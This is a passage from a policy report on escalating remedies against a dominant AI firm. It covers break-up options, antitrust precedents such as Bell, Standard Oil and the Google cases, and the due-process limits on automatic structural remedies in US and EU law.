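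An appeal should not normally postpone access, because a two-year delay can benefit the owner as much as winning. Interfaces should open at once, since they are easy to close again if the owner wins. Shared data is harder to take back, as Google's request for interim relief shows, so a court should decide within weeks whether sharing can begin. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026) gives some reason for patience about the service itself. New providers, including a small European company, have entered since WhatsApp and Messenger had to work with other messaging services, but the report describes these as early effects after two years of the duties.

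## The top tier: separation and break-up

The first three tiers leave Firm A owning its data centres, models and customer contracts. It still has a reason to obstruct its rivals, so a regulator has to keep watching it. A structural remedy can remove that reason, because a cloud company that owns no model has little to gain from slowing down an AI laboratory's training run.

### From growth caps to full break-up

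| Option | What changes for the firm | Example | What set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth cap | It keeps what it has but cannot add to it in certain ways | US limits on bank mergers above 10 per cent of national deposits or liabilities | A number |
| Line-of-business ban | It must stay out of one kind of business | Regional telephone companies barred from making equipment, 1984 | A court decree |
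| Internal separation | One unit gets its own management and rules but keeps the same owner | BT's network arm, Openreach, 2006 | Promises BT made to its regulator |
| Divestiture of a unit | It sells one business or shareholding | Du Pont's shares in General Motors, 1961 | A court ruling on an illegal acquisition |
| Full break-up | It becomes several independent companies | Standard Oil, 1911; AT&T, 1984 | A court order; the settlement of a court case |

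The American bank caps are the clearest example of a numerical limit that applies without a trial. A 1994 law generally stops a bank from buying a bank in another state if the two would together hold more than 10 per cent of the country's deposits. In 2010 Congress added a similar limit based on financial companies' liabilities. A bank with 9 per cent of deposits therefore cannot buy one with 2 per cent, unless an exception applies, such as the one for failing banks. But it can grow from 9 to 11 per cent by attracting customers, and neither cap would force it to sell anything.

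A cap of this kind would do little about AI unless it also covered construction, because the largest companies add computing capacity mainly by building data centres. In the earlier example, Firm A owned 2 million chips and had ordered another million, in a world that would have 10 million the following year. Under a cap of 25 per cent, it could accept only half of the order. If nobody else bought the other 500,000 chips, Firm A would have 26 per cent of the world's 9.5 million, which is still over the cap. A cap on construction therefore works best when other buyers are waiting for the chips. Otherwise, it mostly reduces the world's total computing capacity.

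Regulators have capped a single firm's growth before. After staff at the bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers never asked for, the Federal Reserve barred the bank in 2018 from increasing its total assets, and it kept the cap until 2025. However, the Federal Reserve imposed that cap by an individual order, in response to misconduct.

Internal separation goes further than a cap but is still fairly easy to reverse. To avoid a wider competition inquiry, BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, agreed in 2005 to run its local network through a separate division, Openreach, that had to treat BT's rivals and BT's own retail business alike. The regulator later decided that this separation was not enough, and in 2017 BT agreed to turn Openreach into a distinct company with its own board. BT still owns Openreach, so the group profits when its retail business beats a rival. An AI company's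 cloud division would have the same conflict of interest.

### What American courts require

Courts have seldom gone beyond these milder options. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order dividing Standard Oil, which dominated American oil refining, into 34 companies. According to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022), the United States has broken up only one more company under its anti-monopoly law in the past hundred years.

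The Bell System, AT&T's telephone group, had more than a million employees and over 85 per cent of both local and long-distance service. The Justice Department sued in 1974, alleging that Bell's local companies refused to connect rivals' equipment and long-distance calls. AT&T settled in January 1982, before the judge had ruled. Under the settlement, its local companies became seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984. These companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access and could not manufacture equipment.

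In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split its Windows business from its other software. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the order in 2001. It held that a structural remedy requires a "clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly than a finding of liability does.

This test helped Google keep its Chrome browser. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell Chrome because the browser sends users to Google's search engine by default and accounts for 20 per cent of American searches. The department's own economist estimated that a sale would move about 7 per cent of the market to rivals. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia refused to order a sale. Google's illegal contracts had helped preserve its monopoly, but so had a better product and years of investment, and the court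 could not attribute enough of Google's dominance to the contracts to justify a sale. The department had also not shown that milder remedies would fail without one. Chrome depends on Google's systems for security, storage and sign-in, so a buyer might have received a much worse browser.

The advertising case looked more promising for the government. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally acquired and maintained monopolies in two products, the software websites use to sell advertising space and the exchange that auctions it. Google had entered both markets through acquisitions and had tied the products together. The Justice Department asked her to make Google sell the exchange, AdX. Brinkema refused on 2 September 2026, and the court unsealed her reasons two weeks later.

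National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* reports that the judge accepted that the facts made a structural remedy "arguably closer" than in the search case. The government still failed the causation test, because lawful investment and acquisitions that regulators had cleared also explained Google's position. AdX and the rest of Google share infrastructure with more than 100 million lines of code, and moving systems of that size has taken other projects five to eight years. Google could carry out the conduct remedies within 15 months. One of them, ending a rule that restricted how websites set minimum prices, might by itself cut Google's fee from 20 to about 16.6 per cent, according to the government's own expert.

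Timing counted against a sale in another way. At closing arguments, Brinkema said that conduct remedies could go ahead during an appeal but a divestiture probably could not be enforced as easily, according to Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google’s ad tech empire*.

The Justice Department had argued that Google would find new ways to favour itself, and that only a sale would give competitors the confidence to invest. In its brief, it also warned that conduct remedies would make the court a "central planner" of the industry, the same concern that the Supreme Court raised about forced sharing in *Trinko*. Brinkema answered that "lack of trust alone" cannot justify divestiture, as quoted in National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*.

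Montoya's *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (2026) finds this too generous. The government had shown that Google repeatedly replaced one unfair policy with another and broke remedies that foreign authorities had imposed. Brinkema also criticised the government for having no committed buyer, although interested companies had testified that they could not commit before inspecting the business. Montoya's point about buyers is strong, since hardly anyone will promise billions for a business that may never come up for sale. Outlook Business' *Google Wins US Ad Tech Antitrust Case, Avoids Forced AdX Sale* reports that Google had offered to sell AdX to settle a European investigation, though it told the American court that the two proposals differed.

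The third recent case failed before the judge had to choose a remedy. The Federal Trade Commission wanted Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2012 and 2014. In November 2025 the judge ruled that Meta has no monopoly today because it competes with TikTok and YouTube.

American agencies are now "0-3" in trying to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. None of the three cases is over. The D.C. Circuit will hear appeals on Google search and Meta in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). Digiday's *Google’s antitrust troubles aren’t over* reports that in mid-November the parties to the Google advertising case were still working on the final judgment, and Google intended to appeal the finding that it broke the law.

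Europe may decide differently on much the same advertising conduct. *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the European Commission has said divestiture could be necessary and had not abandoned the idea in September. But a sale ordered by Europe alone is harder to defend because Brinkema found that the products are too integrated to separate.

The causation test is a more basic obstacle for an AI ladder than the difficulty of separating software. If a company reached the top tier by building better models and more data centres, a court could not trace its power to any violation. The fourth tier therefore cannot rely on existing American monopolisation law. It would need a statute that allows a structural remedy based only on the firm's measured position and the failure of the lower tiers.

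### Break-up as a threat held in reserve

In the search case, the government also asked for something close to a graduated response. Google would keep its Android operating system at first. If the government could show after five years that competition had not substantially increased, Google would have to sell Android unless it proved that owning Android had not significantly contributed to the lack of competition. The threat of a forced sale was meant to discourage Google from evading the other remedies.

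The judge quickly rejected the contingent sale of Android. The government had offered no evidence that anyone could separate Android from Google or that a sale would help, and its own economist agreed that the proposal "seemed to go too far". Brinkema turned down a similar contingent sale of Google's advertising software for websites.

An older case gives the idea more support. In 1968 the Supreme Court considered United Shoe Machinery, a monopolist that had been under a milder decree for more than ten years without competition returning. It told the lower court to consider other, "if necessary more definitive" measures. So a court can escalate when a remedy fails. But in that case the court looked at the evidence again at the time, whereas the Android proposal asked the judge to commit five years in advance, without any evidence.

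The resolution plan proposed earlier could supply the missing evidence on feasibility. If a ladder required Firm A to update the plan every year from the second tier onwards, the investigation of feasibility would start before a break-up became urgent.

### What legislators have done

Legislators have sometimes restructured whole industries. By the early 1930s, American electricity and gas suppliers belonged to pyramids of holding companies that let owners control utilities in many states with a small investment at the top. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 instructed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to limit each group, in general, to one connected system and to remove unnecessary layers of ownership. The Act is the best precedent for a fourth tier based on power because it applied even to companies that had not broken the law.

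The US Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 shows how much work a break-up tier involves. The Act treated anyone with 10 per cent of a utility's voting shares as a holding company unless the SEC found otherwise, but the SEC still had to examine each group and hold proceedings before it ordered sales. Companies challenged the law until the Supreme Court upheld its main provisions in 1946, and the reorganisation continued into the 1950s. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

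Section 121 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 crisis, contains a short ladder of its own. It covers bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets, and other financial companies that the Federal Reserve supervises, according to the official text on govinfo. The Federal Reserve must act if its board decides that a company poses a "grave threat" to the country's financial stability and at least two thirds of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's voting members agree. It can then

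1. limit the company's mergers,
2. restrict the products it offers,
3. require it to end certain activities,
4. impose conditions on how it conducts them.

The board can take the fifth step, ordering the company to sell assets, only if it finds the first four inadequate, according to the text on FindLaw. The company has a right to a hearing.

The sequence would suit AI because it makes officials explain why something milder would not work. But no regulator appears to have used Section 121 since 2010. Perhaps no bank has posed a grave threat, or perhaps the power is too drastic to use, like the power to revoke a television licence in Ayres and Braithwaite's example. "Grave threat" has no numerical definition, so officials can always conclude that no bank poses one yet. An AI statute could reduce this problem by requiring officials to publish a decision whenever a firm stayed above the top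 threshold for a set period, even if they decided to do nothing.

So far, numerical rules have limited growth, while governments have mostly broken up existing firms one at a time, after separate proceedings. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 is a partial exception, because it gave all American banks a year to choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities. J.P. Morgan kept its deposits, and some of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley. The Act prohibited every bank from combining the two businesses, so Congress did not need a case against any particular bank. Congress could similarly prohibit any company from both running a large cloud business and developing frontier models. Such a rule would be quicker than a series of trials, but it would also apply to companies without much power.

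### What happened after the break-ups

The best evidence on the results of break-ups comes from the Bell System. Watzinger and Schnitzer counted American patents before and after the break-up, both in technologies where Bell had been active and in similar ones where it had not. This is a difference-in-differences comparison, like the one Naylor and colleagues used for banks. Patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19.0 per cent relative to the others (95 per cent confidence interval 7.0 to 31.1 per cent). That was about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6 per cent of all patents granted to American inventors.

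The people who worried about Bell Laboratories, where researchers had invented the transistor and the solar cell, were partly right. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24 per cent, or 107 patents a year. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated this by comparing Bell with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparators that had followed the same path before the break-up. The figure of 1,065 extra patents is already net of this loss, and Bell's number of important patents did not fall. Research spending in the industry also rose, so companies were probably not just filing more patents for the same research.

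Purchasing seems to explain this. The new regional companies could buy equipment from anyone, and the share they bought from AT&T's factories fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. The number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

The result has two limits as evidence for break-ups. The decree combined separation with a duty of equal access, so the study cannot show the effect of separation alone. Watzinger and Schnitzer reply that regulators had already tried conduct remedies for more than 60 years, which makes it less likely that the access duty produced the whole effect. Bell is also only one case, though they estimate a similar effect for Standard Oil, where patenting in oil technologies rose by 14.9 per cent after 1911 (interval 5.3 to 24.6 per cent).

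The break-up of American Tobacco was less successful. The Supreme Court ordered the company's dissolution in 1911 too, but a few large cigarette makers took its place, and in 1946 the Court upheld the convictions of three of them for conspiring to fix prices and monopolise the trade. Bell and Standard Oil had both controlled a bottleneck that other businesses needed, and separating it opened neighbouring markets to newcomers. Dividing American Tobacco into smaller cigarette companies opened no comparable market. For AI, this favours separating layers, such as cloud and models, over splitting one laboratory into two.

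Companies can also recombine after a break-up. Between 1997 and 2006, one of Bell's seven regional successors bought two of the others, then AT&T itself, then a third regional company. It now uses the AT&T name. Exxon and Mobil, both descended from Standard Oil, merged in 1999.

### Where to divide an AI company

| Cut | What it would achieve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud from model development | The cloud no longer favours its own model | The developer must rent every chip it uses |
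| Chips from cloud | The chip designer has no cloud of its own to supply first | Some clouds design chips only for themselves |
| Model from applications | The developer stops competing with businesses that build on its model | Developers improve the model with data from the application |
| One developer into two | Customers can choose between two suppliers of the same model | Each has half the chips and staff |

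The first cut most resembles the Bell case. Rival laboratories already need Firm A's chips, much as rival carriers needed Bell's local lines. An independent cloud company would want to rent to whichever laboratory paid most, and the model developer could look for a cheaper supplier. The access obligation should still continue for a few years, because long contracts and many personal ties would connect the two businesses at first. A judge supervised the Bell decree until 1996.

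Cutting between layers would do less to lower the measured concentration. Firm A scored 2,800 points in the earlier example, with 25 per cent of computing capacity, 40 per cent of users, 35 per cent of business revenue, 10 per cent of government supply and 30 per cent of frontier capability. If the model developer kept everything except the chips, the two successors would score

25 / 5 = 5 per cent, or 500 points, for the cloud company, and

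(40 + 35 + 10 + 30) / 5 = 23 per cent, or 2,300 points, for the model developer.

The developer would stay in the same band, although it could no longer deny chips to its rivals. The cloud company would no longer be on the scale, despite still owning a quarter of the world's AI chips. An even split into two complete companies would give each 1,400 points and move both down a band. A regulator should therefore choose between these splits based on the harm it wants to end. Separating the cloud company from the developer is enough if the harm is that rival laboratories are denied chips, but if too many customers depend on one model, only a second supplier will help, which the even split would create.

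Creating that second supplier is unusually easy in one respect, because model weights, unlike an oil refinery, can be copied. A regulator can give both successors the same weights, so each could offer Firm A's customers an identical model on the first day without requiring them to rewrite their software.

The company's other assets can't be copied as easily. Each chip and each customer contract has to go to one successor or the other. If Firm A used all its chips for three months to train a new model, a successor with half of them would need about six months for the same run. The lead among frontier models has typically lasted about seven weeks, so both successors could fall behind intact competitors. They could train smaller models instead, which would make them weaker competitors, or rent more chips, which would make them more dependent on a cloud provider.

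Staff can choose which successor to join. If most of the best researchers chose the same one, the other would have a good model but few people able to improve it. The regulator should not stop people from changing jobs, but it could require the old company to fund retention bonuses at both successors and let the weaker one license improvements for the first two years. Without such help, the stronger successor might soon win back most of the customers and recreate Firm A with no merger to review.

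When Standard Oil and AT&T were broken up, their shareholders received shares in the successor companies, so John D. Rockefeller, Standard Oil's founder, kept a stake in every part of his old company. If a founder had controlled Firm A, the same method would leave that person in control of both halves. The order should require anyone with a controlling stake to choose one successor and sell their stake in the other. It should also ban the successors from merging for a long period, perhaps ten years.

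Copying the weights creates a security risk as well. If each company had a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights to thieves in a year, two companies would have a combined chance of

1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8 per cent,

assuming that the risks are independent. The real increase could be larger, because a new company has to build its defences while it is moving people and systems. The second successor should pass a security audit before it receives the weights, and it could use the model through an interface until then. Cutting between cloud and models avoids most of this problem, since only the developer needs its own copy.

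### Safety and national strength

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, has argued for separating cloud infrastructure from AI development. Narechania and Sitaraman also include separation between layers among their remedies. Advocates reason that a company with a conflict of interest will keep finding ways around conduct rules, as the government said of Google, and that regulators cannot inspect every decision about who gets scarce chips. The Bell results support their case on innovation, at least where a bottleneck causes the problem.

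One objection is that separation would weaken safety work. A large laboratory can fund research that brings in no revenue, and it may be willing to delay a release when it has a comfortable lead. Two smaller laboratories would each have less money and a closer competitor. This is a serious argument against dividing a model developer, and it gets stronger as models become more dangerous. It is much weaker against separating a cloud provider from a laboratory, because the safety team would stay intact, although the laboratory might lose a rich parent willing to fund it. The argument also assumes that a dominant laboratory would use its advantage to be cautious. If it did not, no competitor would be strong enough to offer customers a safer alternative.

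Governments also fear losing ground to other countries. The American government had this debate over its lawsuit against AT&T. The Defense Department and others in the Reagan administration pressed William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, to settle, but he said he would litigate "to the eyeballs". This pressure would be stronger over AI. Epoch AI puts Chinese models seven months behind the American frontier on average, and the longer training run in the example above would cut that lead by three months.

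Breaking up one AI company would set back only that company. With about five frontier laboratories, the others could keep the country's lead. The objection that a break-up would endanger this lead becomes much harder to answer if a single company is responsible for the lead, which is also when that company has the most power over its own government. A government that waited until then would probably decide against weakening its only national champion. This is a strong reason to separate cloud from model development while several laboratories are still competitive.

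## Legal limits on imposing severe remedies automatically

A government that might later hesitate to act could bind itself in advance with a statute that separated Firm A's cloud business from its models as soon as the firm's share of computing capacity reached, say, 30 per cent. American and European courts would probably not allow the number alone to trigger the separation. They accept that the rules a firm faces can depend on a number, and they raise few objections when those rules only require reports or audits. But the firm must have a chance to dispute the measurement, and the more a remedy takes away, the earlier the firm must get that chance.

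### General rules and findings about one firm

The US Constitution forbids the government to take property "without due process of law", but legislators do not have to give a hearing to everyone a statute will harm. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915). Colorado had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent, and an owner objected that it had not been given a hearing first. Justice Holmes wrote that general laws may affect people "sometimes to the point of ruin" without a hearing, and that they are protected by their power over those who make the rules.

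Holmes contrasted this with *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), in which a local board decided which property owners would pay for paving a street, and how much. That decision affected relatively few owners, each on individual grounds, so they had a right to a hearing.

Congress could therefore set a threshold of 20 per cent of computing capacity without giving Firm A a hearing, but applying the threshold to Firm A requires a finding about that firm. In an earlier example, Firm A owned 25 per cent of the world's AI chips but controlled only 20 per cent after an adjustment for leases. Firm A must have some chance to dispute how the regulator treated those leases.

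The wording of the statute determines what else the firm can dispute. In 2003 the Supreme Court let Connecticut publish a register of convicted sex offenders without determining whether each was still dangerous, because the law based registration only on the conviction. If a statute requires audits of any firm with 20 per cent of capacity, Firm A can dispute its percentage but not whether it is powerful. If the statute covers "dominant" firms and presumes that a firm with 20 per cent is dominant, Firm A can dispute both its percentage and its dominance.

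Broadcasting law shows how severe the effects of a general rule can be. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) once capped the number of stations that one company could own. In 1956 the Supreme Court let the FCC reject applications above the cap without the hearing that the statute otherwise required, as long as applicants could ask for a waiver. In 1978 the Court upheld a stricter rule that forced sales in 16 communities where one owner held the only daily newspaper and the only local television or radio station. These owners had broken no law, but they broadcast under temporary public licences. AI companies do not need such licences, so the case only weakly supports forcing them to sell data centres.

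### How much of a hearing, and when

The test for what kind of hearing a firm must get comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Courts weigh three factors:

1. the private interest that the decision affects,
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far more procedure would reduce it,
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

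Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed a questionnaire and his medical reports. He could reply in writing before payments stopped, but he could get an oral hearing only afterwards, and a decision typically took more than a year. The Court found this sufficient. A worker who eventually won would receive full back pay, and decisions about disability usually rested on routine medical evidence, which the Court called "sharply focused and easily documented". A hearing adds more when the outcome depends on whether someone is telling the truth.

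The table applies the three factors to Firm A. The last row is an inference because no court has yet ruled on duties of this kind for an AI company.

| | Audit duty | Access duty | Forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Firm A could lose | Auditors' fees and some confidentiality | Revenue, and control over who uses its systems | A business, permanently |
| What a hearing could correct | The measured share, mostly by rechecking records | The price, the security conditions, which rivals qualify | Where to divide the firm, and whether lighter tiers really failed |
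| What the government loses by waiting | Figures that every later tier needs | Months in which rivals may leave the market | Little, since a separation takes years anyway |
| Hearing that courts would probably require | A written objection, while the audit goes ahead | A written reply first and an oral hearing soon after | A full hearing before the order |

The reason the answers differ so much can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose a hearing would cut the risk of a wrongful order from 10 to 4 per cent. If a wrongful audit costs Firm A $10 million, the hearing saves 0.06 × $10 million = $600,000 on average, which may be less than the hearing costs. If a wrongful sale destroys $20 billion of value, the hearing saves 0.06 × $20 billion = $1.2 billion on average. Judges applying the *Mathews* factors have to make much the same comparison, though they don't calculate it this way.

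Audits face a further limit from a 2015 Supreme Court decision, which struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand. The Court objected that a hotel could be punished for refusing before any neutral person had reviewed the demand. Firm A should likewise be able to take a disputed request for records to a judge before it risks a fine for refusing.

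### Acting first and hearing the firm later

Sometimes the government may act before any hearing. In May 1946 federal officials took over a Californian savings association without notice, alleging that its managers were unfit and ran it unsafely. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law that allowed this. The Court admitted that the takeover was "a drastic procedure", but reasoned that a lender's credit could not survive a public investigation and that bank supervisors had almost always worked this way. The association had also accepted the possibility of a takeover in its charter.

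Most of that reasoning doesn't apply to AI. Firm A's customers will not leave overnight because a regulator is studying its market share, and AI supervision has no comparable history. AI companies also have no federal charters, although Representative Jayapal's bill would create them.

*Fahey* better supports a temporary freeze, when waiting would let Firm A complete a merger that would be hard to undo. Courts then ask how soon the firm will get a hearing. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld the suspension of a bank president facing criminal charges, under a statute that required a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within another 60.

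In March 2026 the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes, after the company had insisted on contract terms against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, and that the lack of notice violated due process. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that she found officials had misunderstood the technology, an error the company could have "readily dispelled".

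A month later, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation and rejected the due process claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has challenged that ruling. Courts tend to require less procedure when the government invokes national security, so the California decision is probably the better guide to a ladder based on market position. It also suggests that automatic triggers can benefit firms, because a published threshold makes it harder for officials to punish a critic.

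### Property and named firms

The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and this matters most for access duties. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by making farms admit union organisers for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year, but it distinguished farms from businesses already open to the public. Firm A's cloud already serves outside customers, which helps the government's case. The government would have a harder case for requiring access to a model that Firm A has never offered to anyone.

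A fair price would help in both situations. Courts have long let regulators set utilities' prices if the owners can earn a reasonable return, and in 2002 the Supreme Court upheld a cost-based formula for setting rental prices for telephone networks. Applying these cases to AI models is still an inference.

In a forced sale, the owners receive money or shares. The Supreme Court rejected a claim for compensation in 1946, when it upheld the break-up of the utility holding companies. A very short deadline would make a sale more vulnerable to legal challenge, because buyers who know that Firm A must sell will offer less.

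A ladder could also violate the ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or an easily identified group without a trial. A top threshold that only one firm could meet would invite this objection. But naming a firm does not by itself make a law a bill of attainder. Appeals courts upheld parts of a 1996 law that restricted the Bell telephone companies by name, because they regarded the restrictions as regulation rather than punishment.

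In 2024 Congress went further and gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market. The appeals court in Washington rejected both the attainder and the property claims, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law against a free-speech challenge, the only question it considered. This is probably the closest modern American example of a sale ordered by statute, but Congress justified it by the risk of control by a foreign adversary, which is a different kind of reason from a domestic company's market share. If legislators announced that they wanted to punish Firm A, its lawyers could also use those statements as evidence for an attainder claim.

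### Fines, levies and juries

Even small fines can be hard to impose automatically. The SEC used to impose some penalties for fraud through its in-house judges. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant facing such a penalty is entitled to a jury, partly because the charge resembled ordinary fraud. Filing false figures about computing capacity also looks much like fraud, so a regulator could not automatically fine Firm A 1 per cent of its revenue when an audit found a false report.

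An agency can still begin the process. In June 2026 the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold the FCC's procedure for penalising telephone companies. The FCC had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million for mishandling customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that such an order is not binding. A company may refuse to pay, and the Justice Department must then prove the whole case to a jury. No interest builds up in the meantime, and the FCC may not use the unpaid penalty against the company in other proceedings.

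By the same reasoning, a regulator should not move Firm A up a tier because of a fine that no court has confirmed. The Justice Department can also decline to sue, which is a risk when a company has allies in government. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could let an agency bring its own cases.

A levy would be easier to collect automatically. Agencies have traditionally been allowed to decide some matters without a jury, including revenue collection, and courts have long let tax authorities collect first and hear objections later. The levy suggested earlier as a substitute for the bank surcharge could therefore rise automatically with Firm A's score, as long as Congress set the rates and the levy was not in substance a fine. Judges have traditionally ordered forced sales without a jury, but these sales still need the fuller hearing that *Mathews* implies.

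### How MetLife escaped designation

A decision that ignores the agency's own rules can be overturned even if the agency gave the company a generous hearing. In December 2014 the Financial Stability Oversight Council decided by nine votes to one that financial distress at the insurer MetLife could threaten the stability of the United States. This designation placed MetLife under Federal Reserve supervision. The company had met the council's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, only MetLife sued among the four companies the council had designated.

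In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Collyer (2016) rescinded the designation on two grounds. The first was that the council had departed from its 2012 guidance, in which it promised to consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. The council declined to do so and denied that it had changed its policy.

Under the guidance, a threat also had to be severe enough to cause significant damage to the wider economy. The council pointed to possible losses, such as those to investors who held $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife security, but it never estimated how much they would lose or how the damage would spread.

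Judge Collyer's second ground was that the council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. She relied on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for ignoring costs when it decided to regulate power plants. MetLife had argued that billions of dollars in new costs could make it more likely to get into financial trouble, and the council never answered that argument.

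The government announced an appeal within days of the ruling, but no appeals court ever decided it. After a change of administration, both sides agreed to end the case in January 2018, and by that October the council had released the other three companies. The council's 2019 guidance called for analyzing costs and the likelihood of distress, but the council dropped both requirements in 2023. The Supreme Court has clearly stated the settled rule that an agency may not silently abandon its own policy, but the duty to weigh the cost of each designation rests on one trial judge's reading of one statute.

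An AI ladder could avoid both problems. The judge observed that the council's reasoning would have suited another test in the same Act, which allows designation based on a company's size and connections alone. An AI statute could use a firm's position as its test, so officials would not have to predict a disaster. Congress could also weigh the costs once, when it set the thresholds. The same Act imposes stricter standards on the largest American banks, those with assets above a stated figure, so they have no individual designation to challenge.

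### What EU law requires

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives firms a right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual decision against them, and a right to challenge that decision in court. It also protects property and the freedom to conduct a business. Legislators may limit these last two rights if the limits are proportionate. A limit is proportionate if it serves its aim, no milder measure would serve that aim equally well, and the burden is not excessive.

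The hearing can be brief. A firm that meets the Digital Markets Act's thresholds submits its counterarguments in writing when it notifies the Commission that it meets them. ByteDance challenged this procedure unsuccessfully. Before a more severe decision, the firm has at least 14 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings.

A hearing can come after the measure takes effect when surprise is essential. In *Kadi* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the authorities could freeze a terrorism suspect's assets without warning. It still annulled the measure against him because they had not afterwards disclosed the evidence to him or given him a chance to answer it.

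European law is fairly favourable to access duties. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), a pay-television company with exclusive football rights had to let a public broadcaster use short extracts in its news, and could charge no more than the extra cost of providing access. The Court of Justice upheld this as a proportionate limit on the freedom to conduct a business. Sharing short news extracts is a much smaller imposition than renting out a fifth of Firm A's computing capacity, so the case supports cost-based access to data and interfaces better than it supports forced rental of chips.

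Structural remedies face a stricter test than behavioural ones. Under Regulation 1/2003, which governs EU competition enforcement, the Commission may impose a structural remedy only if no equally effective behavioural remedy exists, or if the behavioural remedy would burden the company more. A market share cannot prove either point. If Firm A held 45 per cent of computing capacity, the Commission would still have to show why stronger access duties would not be enough. Three years of inspectors' tests in which rivals kept getting worse service despite repeated orders would be good evidence.

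EU legislators could write a different test for AI, but the Charter would still require proportionality. Dutch energy law offers some support for this approach. In 2006 the Netherlands required energy groups to separate their local networks from their production and supply businesses, whether or not they had misbehaved. The Court of Justice accepted in 2013 that such a rule could be justified, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld it in 2015. That law covered a whole industry, so a rule separating cloud services from model development at every large company would resemble it more closely than an order against Firm A alone.

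Fines are simpler in Europe. The Commission can impose them itself, and judges may then cancel, reduce or increase them.

### Drafting choices that should survive

A ladder can still move quickly if crossing a threshold starts a procedure with short deadlines. The time limits below are illustrative.

| Drafting choice | What is settled | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Audits start once the verified share passes the threshold, while the firm objects in writing | Legislators can set a general threshold without hearing each firm | Courts would regard a concentration audit as a modest burden |
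| Access duties follow from a presumption that the firm has 45 days to rebut | A written procedure can be enough when the facts are well documented | 45 days is enough for disputes about price and security |
| A freeze on certain deals starts at once, with a hearing within 30 days, and lapses after 90 days without a decision | Urgent temporary measures can come before a hearing if one follows promptly | Courts would regard a merger by a dominant AI firm as urgent enough |
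| Crossing the top threshold opens a separation case but does not decide it | A full hearing before the order satisfies the right to be heard | Courts would allow a single AI firm's separation without any violation |

A presumption stays quick to apply only if the statute limits what the firm may argue. Firm A could dispute the count, the treatment of leases and the claim that a lighter duty would fail. It could not dispute whether concentration is harmful in general, because legislators would have settled that when they passed the law. The freeze should only preserve the present situation, so Firm A could keep serving customers and training models while the regulator examined its merger.

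If a case opens automatically, officials do not have to decide whether to start one, which is the decision they are most likely to avoid. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can choose whether to investigate a gatekeeper for systematic breaches. An AI statute could instead require a separation case to begin within 20 working days of the audited figure and end within a year with the published decision proposed in the previous section.

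Legislators should publish their estimate of each tier's costs when they set its threshold, and the regulator should announce any change in its guidance before applying it. Legislators should also add a severability clause, so that if a court strikes down one tier, the others stay in force. Without that clause, a successful challenge to the separation procedure might end the audits as well.

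## Deciding which tiers are automatic and who carries out each

Courts would probably accept automatic audits and reject automatic break-ups. For the responses to AI power concentration that fall in between, legislators have to decide where an official's judgement would improve the response and where it would mainly delay it. American bank regulation has dealt with the same question since 1991 through prompt corrective action, which is probably the most complete system of graduated responses in force.

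### How prompt corrective action works

The U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* requires supervisors to sort banks into five categories by capital and to treat them more strictly as it falls. The thresholds below come from OCC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), the rules of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Each set of four figures gives total capital, core capital and common equity as percentages of risk-weighted assets, then core capital as a percentage of average total assets. (Bankers call core capital "tier 1", which has nothing to do with the tiers of an AI ladder.)

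| Category | Ratios (%) | What applies without a decision | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|---|
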